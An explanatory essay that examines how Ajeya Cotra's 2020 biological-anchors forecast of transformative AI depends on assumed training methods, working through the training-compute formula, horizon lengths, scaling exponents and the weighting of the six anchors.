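# How far biological-anchor forecasts of AI timelines depend on assumed training methods

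## What a biological-anchor forecast is and where training methods enter it

A biological-anchor forecast uses quantities from biology to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters start from quantities such as the number of operations a human brain performs in a second or over a lifetime, estimate from them how much computation it would take to train the AI, and then work out when someone will be able to pay for that much. The best-known forecast of this type is by Ajeya Cotra, who made it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) takes "transformative" to mean roughly a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, and gives a median date of about 2050.

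A biological-anchor forecast is only partly based on biology. A forecaster can use the brain's computing speed to guess how large an AI system has to be. The computation needed to train a system of that size depends on how people will train it, which nobody knew in 2020. Forecasters had to guess that too, and they have argued ever since about how much the predicted dates depend on that guess.

### Training a neural network

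Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of multiplications and additions that turn an input (a photograph, a passage of text) into an output (a label, a probability for each word that might come next). A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in those multiplications. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has more than a hundred billion parameters. They start out random, so at first the output is useless.

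Training sets the model's parameters. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), compares it to trial and error on a massive scale. In his example, a network processes a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", and after each one training adjusts its wiring to make the right answer more likely on similar cases. Each labelled photograph is one sample, the unit of experience the network learns from. Training usually makes these adjustments by gradient descent, which computes whether a slight increase in each parameter would have made the output better or worse, then moves every parameter a small step in the better direction. The rule is the same for every sample and task, and it needs a great many samples. Cotra points out that GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 3,000 years of reading at human speed, and was still much less useful than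 a person at almost any job involving language.

Training methods differ in what they use as samples. Cotra's sketch of how to automate customer-service calls uses the main methods. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in text from the internet. The network outputs a probability for each possible next word, and gradient descent corrects it against the word that came next. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means continuing the same training on a smaller, more specialised set of samples, in this case transcripts of real service calls. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a score, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the sketch, customers or supervisors rate the calls, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating serves as the score.

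The compute needed for training depends heavily on how often the model gets a learning signal. Next-word prediction gives one with every word, while reinforcement learning on whole calls might give one every few minutes. Cotra defines effective horizon length as how much experience, in subjective seconds, a model must process to get one useful learning signal. (A subjective second is the amount of experience that corresponds to one second of a human's.) A model that gets its signal after a subjective year has to run about thirty million times as long per sample as one that gets it after a subjective second.

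The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data. In a simple network, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs, and calculating the corrections to the parameters roughly triples that, to six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 has about 10^11 parameters and was trained on about 3 × 10^11 tokens, so its training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Larger models also need more data, and Cotra estimates that a model that does ten times as much computation per subjective second takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

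Running the finished network takes far less computation than training it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), notes that GPT-3 runs on a medium-sized computer, perhaps ten times better than an average desktop, and that training it on a similar machine would take tens to hundreds of years.

### Forecasts from the brain's running speed

Earlier forecasters left the cost of training out of their estimated dates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which he thought was the nerve tissue that could best be compared with a computer program. A retina performs about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it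 takes 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing and projected that machines of that speed would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his estimate for the brain had risen from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match his estimate by 2020 or 2030. A decade later he expected a $1,000 computer to match the new estimate, which was ten times higher, by about 2030. This required a hundred times as much speed per dollar, but the date stayed about the same because prices had begun to fall faster.

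The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that people disputed the software more than the hardware. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, extended a similar chart of the fastest supercomputers to about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020. That was beyond both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures for the brain. Legg argued that speed should matter because with more computing power, researchers can search more candidate programs, and the program they need to find can be less efficient.

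None of these calculations required an assumption about how the machine would acquire its abilities. Moravec did imagine factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would process large training sets and copy the results into each robot. But he based his predicted date on the power of the robot's own computer. According to Alexander's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later criticized Cotra's report too, thought this was Moravec's mistake.

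The omission is very large when measured in FLOP. Cotra's central estimate is that a transformative model would run at 10^16 FLOP per second, and Alexander observes that a supercomputer in Japan could already do ten times that. But that machine would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^30 FLOP, his rounded figure for training a model of that size with frequent feedback.

### Two curves

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the training run. To estimate this, she had to assume a training method, and she chose the one then in use, gradient descent on a very large neural network, with the architectures and algorithms of 2020 as the baseline. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work between May 2019, three months after GPT-2's release, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3's.

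The forecast combines two curves, according to Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter. One is the training requirement, the total FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of a given year. It falls as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed was measured to halve every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers were less likely to be working directly on reducing the computation needed to train one, and she used a halving time of two to three years. She also capped the total reduction at between one and five orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100,000).

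The other curve is the computation that the richest developer can afford, which rises as chips get cheaper and spending grows. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra projected that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

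The forecast date is where the curves cross. Suppose training would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. By 2025 better algorithms have cut this to about 8 × 10^33 FLOP, and $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26, so the gap is a little over seven orders of magnitude. Together the three trends narrow the gap by about 0.4 of an order of magnitude a year, and the curves meet in the mid-2040s. Cotra's curves flatten as they near their limits, which pushes the crossing somewhat later. While all three trends run at full speed, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. Once spending hits its ceiling, in the early 2040s on these numbers, the same change moves it by closer to four years.

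The full model treats the computation required as a probability distribution and the computation affordable in each year as a single value. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's value.

Strictly speaking, this gives the year in which somebody could pay for the final training run. Cotra called this her proxy for the arrival of transformative AI in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defended the proxy in a 2022 summary of her report, arguing that many successful deep-learning algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them. Transformative AI could still arrive later or sooner than the proxy suggests. Shah lists data, training environments and reliability among the things that could delay a developer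 who has the computation. It could arrive sooner if someone finds a cheaper route than training one giant model, or if a lopsided system transforms the economy without matching humans at everything. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel.

### Six ways to estimate the requirement

Most of the report deals with the height of the falling curve in 2020. Cotra made six estimates of it, each based on a different biological anchor or assumption about feedback. Four of them start from a figure of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, which she multiplied by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

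| Anchor | Premise | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, plus a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with one learning signal per subjective second to 17 subjective minutes | 10^31 FLOP |
| Genome | A network with the brain's speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and one signal per 1 to 32 subjective years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |
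| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with one signal per 17 subjective minutes to 12 subjective days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with one signal per 12 subjective days to 32 subjective years | 10^38 FLOP |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP |

The three neural-network rows describe the same brain-sized system and differ only in how often training yields a useful signal. Their medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, and no measurement of brains could narrow that gap.

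Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a forecast, which Alexander summarizes as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability by 2100 could not have exceeded 90%, because she assigned 10% to the case in which none of the anchors is high enough, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought medians anywhere from 2040 to 2080 were plausible.

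Measuring how far the forecast depends on the training method requires knowing which assumptions about training change the compute requirement, and by how many orders of magnitude. Even a large change in the requirement may move the forecast date only slightly, because the trends behind the forecast are exponential. When Alexander changed the weights and several of the trends at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later. Cotra did not know which method would produce transformative AI, so she spread her probability over several possibilities. This accounts for the uncertainty only if those possibilities include the method that turns out to work, or at least one that needs a similar amount of compute.

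## The 2020 formula for training cost and how far each input moves it

Four of the six anchors, the three neural-network ones and the genome, use the same formula for the training requirement. Cotra writes it as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model does in a subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that turn a parameter count into an amount of data, so K × P^α is the number of samples that training needs. Each sample takes H subjective seconds of experience, and each of those seconds costs F operations. The lifetime and evolution anchors skip the formula and estimate the total directly.

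Only F comes from the study of brains. H, K and α describe training, and P depends on how people build networks. Cotra gave most of these inputs a probability distribution. The central values are about 10^16 for F, 3 × 10^14 for P and 0.8 for α. She uses 1,700 for K in her one numerical example.

### From the brain's speed to a parameter count

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed. Cotra explained to Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, that the central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second assumes each synapse (a connection between two neurons) fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Neurons may also do something complicated internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to change the total much.

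Her factor of ten between the brain and a model is a judgement about the network designs of 2020, and it combines two adjustments. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, and added about two because human designs tend to be worse than nature's. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, see in more detail and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but take far more resources to make.

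Getting from F to P requires the number of operations a network does per parameter per second, which Cotra estimated by multiplying two ranges. In common network designs, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. A model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She based this range on how often synapses fire (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak (about 2.5 words a second) and read (about four), and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds, which a model could match by running four to ten times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

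The middle of that range, counting in factors of ten, is 10^15. Cotra chose a somewhat lower number because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, and she expected developers to try to use less of it. She assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the human brain has synapses.

Some designs don't keep to this ratio. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did a huge amount of computation with few learned parameters. Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each run, so it has far more parameters than a model that does the same amount of computation using all of them. Deriving P from this ratio therefore assumes that future methods will roughly keep to it, although the step looks like a conversion of units.

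### How much data a network of that size needs

The exponent α determines how quickly the data requirement grows with network size. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of samples needed if α is 1, and raises it by about 74% if α is 0.8.

The evidence on α available in 2020 conflicted. Many theoretical results implied a value of 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI researchers published that January, implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on which of its measures one used. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, from 2017, implied 1.39 across several kinds of prediction task. Cotra gave more weight to the OpenAI paper because it dealt with the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy, while the 2017 paper dealt with the smallest dataset that a network of a given size cannot memorise. She chose a median of 0.8 with a wide spread.

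Both papers studied networks that learn to predict from fixed examples. Cotra assumed that the same law would hold for reinforcement learning and counted each horizon's worth of experience as one sample. Fitting the law to the reinforcement-learning runs of the time would have changed the results by about an order of magnitude. The assumption may be less reliable than that suggests, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that an arbitrary reinforcement-learning environment need not have a scaling law.

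How much α matters depends on whether K changes too. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 while leaving K at 1,700 increases the training requirement almost 800-fold. That exaggerates the effect, because the law has to fit existing networks. If both versions of the law have to match GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they differ only in the extrapolation from there to 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the requirement rises about fourfold. The effect grows with the distance of the extrapolation. When experiments in 2022 pointed to an α of 1, Jacob Hilton calculated, in a comment on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times as much computation as Cotra's exponent implied.

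### The sums for three horizons

With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for each subjective second of horizon length. The table applies this rate to the middle of each of Cotra's three horizon bands.

| Band | Middle of the band | Formula with central values | Printed median |
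|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 subjective seconds | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 subjective hours | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 subjective year | 2 × 10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

The printed medians are all lower than the sums, by different amounts, and part of this looks like rounding. Each horizon differs from the next by a factor of 1,000, so the medians should too, but they differ by a factor of about 3,000. Epoch AI gives 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 for the same three distributions, which differ by a factor of about 300. Medians of 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would have the right spacing, and the first and last of these could each be rounded up or down to a power of ten.

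That leaves a factor of about seven, which probably comes from K. The code behind the forecast uses a central estimate of roughly 1.6 × 10^11 samples for a network with a trillion parameters. A K of 1,700 gives about 7 × 10^12, some forty times as many. With the code's figure, the medium-horizon requirement is 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which is below the printed median, presumably because the code combines whole distributions rather than just their central values. Fitting the law to GPT-3's parameter count and training data gives an intermediate K of about 300 and a medium-horizon requirement of 4 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the printed median. K is therefore uncertain by perhaps an order of magnitude in either direction, even for networks that people had already trained.

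### Changing one input at a time

These are the effects of changing a single input, starting from the central values.

| Change | Training requirement rises by a factor of | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| F ten times higher, with P rising in step | 63 | 1.8 |
| P ten times higher, F unchanged | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| K ten times higher | 10 | 1 |
| α raised from 0.8 to 1, K refitted to GPT-3 | about 4 | 0.6 |
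| α raised from 0.8 to 1, K unchanged | about 800 | 2.9 |
| H raised from one subjective second to one subjective year | 3 × 10^7 | 7.5 |

A tenfold rise in F raises the training computation about 63-fold, because each sample takes ten times as much computation and the larger P requires 6.3 times as many samples. A tenfold error in the brain's speed therefore moves the forecast date by roughly four to seven years, given how fast affordable computation grows and algorithms improve in the model.

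Cotra told Filan that the brain's speed was the most important input and the horizon length, H, the second most important. In the 2020 report, however, she calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. These statements are compatible because the brain's speed affects all six anchors, directly or indirectly, while H affects only four but has plausible values that cover nine orders of magnitude. Raising H from a second to a year, which is most of that range, delays the forecast by roughly two or three decades.

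### What counts as one sample

In the same interview, she explained the horizon by asking what counts as a data point. A data point might be a single word, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a hard math problem before checking the answer. In evolution, it is most of an animal's life, which is how long it takes to see whether the animal reproduces.

Filan asked whether this was another name for noise in the learning signal. Cotra thought the two were related but separate. Suppose developers train a network to classify photographs and flip a coin each time to decide whether to tell it if it was right. The network will need more photographs, but it can process them all at once because none of its answers depends on the others. By contrast, a robot learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put on a pot, wait for it to boil and pour a cup before anyone can judge the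 result, even though that result may be perfectly clear. More parallel data can make up for the noise, but the delay requires either a long wait for each sample or a substitute reward for the intermediate steps.

She kept noise and horizon length separate because she expected them to change differently. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones behind her scaling law, but horizons were getting longer. In 2015, the settings for reinforcement learning on Atari games trained the model to optimize over roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020, the figure for StarCraft and Dota 2 was five to ten minutes.

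The formal definition of effective horizon length, H, caused some confusion. Epoch AI restates it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. One commenter on the draft pointed out that an amount of data is a quantity of information, while the report measures H in subjective seconds. H must be in subjective seconds per sample for the formula to give a result in FLOP. The commenter also saw little connection between the definition and the quantity the formula needs, which is closer to the amount of experience a model requires to get as much out of one sample as a person would.

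The units can work for text. People read three or four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. The commenter regarded this conversion as an unstated leap of faith. It does depend on the task having a natural human speed, and it doesn't answer the second complaint, about the purpose of the definition.

Another commenter questioned whether doubling H should double the data required, and suggested that the relationship might take a different mathematical form. Cotra agreed that this mattered a great deal, and said it had implicitly led her to put more weight on short horizons and on the possibility that all the anchors were too low. She still expected a proportional relationship in clean cases. For example, she predicted that inserting a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game would double the computation needed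 for training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) later found, in an experiment on a toy problem, that only part of the data requirement was proportional to the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that it is quite hard to get quantitative predictions out of the idea.

### Why the horizon might be years long

Cotra thought that networks trained on short horizons, with feedback every few minutes or less and methods close to those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Her examples include telemarketing, booking appointments, routine coding, and factory jobs such as folding and gluing, all of which divide into short, repetitive pieces.

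She was less sure that such networks would be transformative. To raise economic growth tenfold, a model would have to replace people across a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. In either case it would face situations its training data did not cover and have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

Gradient descent is nowhere near that efficient. Professional StarCraft and Dota players reach their level after a few years of practice. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while OpenAI's Dota program trained on 7,000. Cotra suggested that people do better because they can reason about what to conclude from an experience. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, and she doubted that researchers would hand-design a replacement nearly as efficient as human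 learning.

The alternative is meta-learning, in which developers use gradient descent to find a network that has its own, better way of learning new tasks. Cotra's best guess was that evolution produced human learning in a similar way, by selecting over many generations for animals whose brains learned well. A generation lasted months or years for most of that time. If it takes that long to find out which of two similar brains learns better, training a network to learn well could also require samples that last months or years.

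In one version of such a training run, many copies of the model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. In another, the model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person judges the result. The model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human thinks, or training would take too long to be practical.

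This is a much weaker claim than the evolution anchor's, because it takes only the length of a generation from evolution and assumes that gradient descent is the search method. Even so, a generation is a crude guide. Animals live for years for many reasons besides testing how well they learn, and Cotra offered the figure as a naive default that could turn out far too high. She listed several ways researchers might train for long tasks with frequent feedback. GPT-3 was also an early hint that training on short horizons can produce some ability to learn on the spot. It was trained only on next-word prediction but could pick up new language tasks from a few examples in its input. Cotra noted that these were mostly tasks a person could do in under a minute from a description alone.

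If meta-learning is so important, it may seem odd that it had achieved so little by 2020. Cotra's explanation was that nobody had spent enough on it, and she tested this with a rough estimate of what it would cost to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Learning a game takes a person several hours, so she assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the network would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula then gives

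3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

which would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed version of the sum has 10^11 in place of 3 × 10^9 as the parameter count. That would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a price of about $4 billion, so it must be a slip.) A company would hardly spend $200 million to have a model learn video games quickly, and on this estimate the lack of a demonstration was no evidence against long horizons.

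### Mixing short and long horizons

Real training would probably combine feedback at many intervals. A StarCraft player, for example, needs reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and a strategy for the whole game. The effective horizon length is then an average over all the samples, and a few samples with very long horizons can dominate it.

Cotra describes three views of how long the average horizon might be. On one, the network learns nearly all it needs by predicting text, images and so on. The concepts it builds up carry over to longer tasks with a little extra training, so the average horizon stays short. On another, some fixed share of the samples has to be long. If 1% of them last a subjective year, the average is at least three and a half days, even if every other sample is a single word. She found this view the most intuitive at the start of her research but ended up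 very uncertain.

The remaining view assumes that skills carry over partially from each timescale to the next. She models this with a single number, q, which is the share of samples that goes to the shortest timescale, one subjective second. The same share of the remaining samples goes to the next timescale, ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2 and 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8.

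Changing this one number, which nobody had measured, therefore moves the training requirement by about five orders of magnitude. At 0.2, about 13% of the samples are at the 32-year timescale, and they account for nearly the whole average. At 0.8, only about one sample in two million is that long, but those samples still contribute more than half of the 15-minute average. Even a small amount of training at the longest timescale takes a lot of compute, so the total depends mostly on how little of it developers need. Cotra thought that different intuitions about this mixture explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

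### Replacing the brain's synapses with the genome

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters. Evolution searched among genomes rather than setting each synapse in the brain separately, and a human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information. If researchers could also search among compact descriptions of a large network, P would be about 7.5 × 10^8, or 400,000 times smaller than in the neural-network anchors. Under the formula, this reduces training compute by about four and a half orders of magnitude. The reduction outweighs the effect of the longer horizon, which Cotra put at about five subjective years on average, so the median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP is below even the medium-horizon anchor's.

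The estimate is also less uncertain than those for the neural-network anchors, partly because biologists know the size of the genome quite precisely. Networks with about a billion parameters also already existed in 2020, so the scaling law needs little extrapolation and an error in α matters less. According to Epoch AI, the anchor has no short-horizon version because it treats training as a search like evolution's, but more efficient because it can use gradients, and evolution gets very infrequent feedback on how good a genome is.

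Nobody in 2020 knew how to build such a network. It would do more than ten million operations per parameter per second, compared with 1,000 at the top of the range for ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one soon without understanding how the genome directs the brain's growth. She also doubted that gradient descent would work well on it. If it didn't, the scaling law behind the estimate would not apply. In their interview, Filan brought up HyperNEAT, a method in which a small evolved network sets the connection strengths of a much larger one, but said that it almost certainly does not work.

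She found another reading of the genome anchor more plausible, in which the network is an ordinary one with a brain's worth of parameters and the genome's size indicates only how much of the training has to involve long horizons. If evolution stored what it learned over generations in 750 megabytes, perhaps only about that much has to be learned from samples that last years, and the network can learn the rest from frequent feedback.

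Some commenters on the draft rejected the analogy in both forms. An adult brain contains much that the person learned during life, and one commenter argued that the genome is more like a network's design and learning rule than its trained parameters. A lifetime would then correspond to a single training run, and developers might need 10 to 100 runs to find a design that works. That would put the requirement only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor.

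Cotra used the video-game example again to argue against the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so she used 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and kept the same network speed and one-hour horizon. She got a cost of $2.25 million, though the figures she gives multiply to $2.7 million. Many groups could have afforded that, yet nobody had a model that learned games as quickly as people do. She took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

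The comparison is of limited use because the two estimates use different rules for data. In the $200 million estimate, the scaling law requires about 22 samples per parameter, whereas Cotra assumed one sample per parameter in the $2.25 million estimate. With the scaling law applied to both, the ordinary network still costs $200 million and the genome version costs about $77 million. It is unsurprising that nobody had spent even $77 million on teaching a model to pick up video games.

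## How the 2020 report spread its bets over training methods

Nobody in 2020 knew which of the six anchors, if any, described a training method that would work, so Cotra gave each anchor a weight. The weight is her probability that the anchor roughly describes the least compute-intensive training run able to produce a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then combined the six distributions into a mixture by adding them in proportion to their weights.

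| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Higher still | 10% | 100% |

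(Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.)

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the training formula, so readers have to work backwards from the totals to find what these anchors imply about training.

### Learning as cheaply as a child

A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times as much as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

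Cotra thought a median of 10^24 was too low and raised it to 10^27, an adjustment she called somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 and AlphaStar had already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and neither was transformative. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like or how objects move, which a network would have to learn or researchers would have to build in.

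She also drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technology with nature. Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report, found that human artifacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Training a model seemed to her more like making a brain than running one.

One way this anchor could be right is if a transformative model is much smaller than a brain, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and can learn from feedback every one to ten seconds. With about as many parameters as operations per second, it would be roughly GPT-3's size or a few times larger. The formula then gives between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, in line with the anchor. Cotra thought this unlikely because it would make human designs far more efficient than the brain.

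The other is that the model is as large as Cotra expected but learns from far less data. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^27 FLOP covers 10^11 subjective seconds, about as much experience as GPT-3 had. Under the scaling law, the model would need 6.5 × 10^14 samples. Even with one sample every second, researchers would have to reduce the data requirement about 6,500-fold. Cotra allowed them two to five years to do this, and knew of no plausible way to do it that fast.

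### Repeating evolution

Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. To estimate how much computation animals performed at any one time, Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems perform perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. About 10^21 of them are alive at once, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second. All the people alive today perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, and for most of the period there were no people, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode. Multiplying 10^25 FLOP per second by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

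She did not lower the estimate, though she could see ways for a search to be more efficient than evolution. Animal populations grow as large as their habitat allows, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and survival is a noisy test of how good a brain is. But adjusting for this would have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon one, which seemed wrong for a hypothesis meant to assume a less efficient search than gradient descent. She also suspected that the total was too low because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

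For 10^41 FLOP to be required, modern network designs and training algorithms would have to save almost no computation compared with natural selection starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen cells. Developers might, for example, train a network a hundred times larger than Cotra expected, or give a smaller one far more experience than the scaling law predicts.

AlphaStar is evidence that artificial training can be more efficient than evolution. Its training run used less computation than evolution performed in one second, so if the two were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Similarly, Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

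The estimate may still understate the compute needed to repeat evolution, because it counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Animals evolved in a world that responded to what they did, and a rerun on a computer would have to simulate that world too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects several estimates of how much compute that would take. Nuño Sempere's range is 5 × 10^27 FLOP to at least 4 × 10^29, which is negligible next to 10^41. The low end equals 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second for the whole period, about what a home computer needs to run a video game. At the other extreme, simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60 FLOP.

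An environment with an intermediate level of detail might be feasible. If developers used as much compute on the environment as on the neurons, they would have 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That would be enough to simulate simple physics, but nothing close to chemistry.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence and gave up. They pointed out that an estimate for a smaller world with fewer animals would measure how much computation people speculate evolution could have used, rather than how much it did use. So the evolution anchor also depends on the training method, because the biological estimate covers only the process that happened, and no developer would copy that process exactly.

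Their review also covers criticisms of the biological total itself. Jennifer Lin argued that the estimate leaves out evolution's search through possible brain designs. Ege Erdil objected on anthropic grounds that observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, and evolving intelligence might typically take up to a million times as much computation.

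Erdil also estimated 10^45 FLOP from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, assuming the least energy per operation that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of the human body or brain instead and got 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. This only weakly confirms that figure, because the choice of conversion rate alone changed the estimate by more than four orders of magnitude.

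### Ruling out the cheapest training runs

The anchors' distributions are wide, and some originally gave a fair amount of probability to training runs that companies could already afford. Cotra made what she called an "efficient markets" argument that if such a run were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or be making enormous amounts of money from less powerful ones. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million, and large companies could have spent much more if they had expected a profit.

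She therefore assigned zero probability to any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, the reduction shrank steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^25 kept half of its original probability. She made no reduction above 10^27 FLOP, an amount of computation that would have cost about $10 billion at 2020 prices. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%, while the others lost less than 5%. Rescaling the remaining probability raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

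One commenter on the draft thought the cut was one-sided. The commenter argued that deep learning's recent progress, though perhaps less impressive than one would expect if transformative AI were one order of magnitude away, was much more impressive than one would expect if it were fifteen orders of magnitude away.

The argument also assumes that companies knew what to train. Cotra's requirement covers models that researchers could design with two to five years of work, starting from 2020 algorithms. Researchers had not yet done some of that work, so the absence of a transformative model in 2020 is weaker evidence about those designs than about the ones companies already had.

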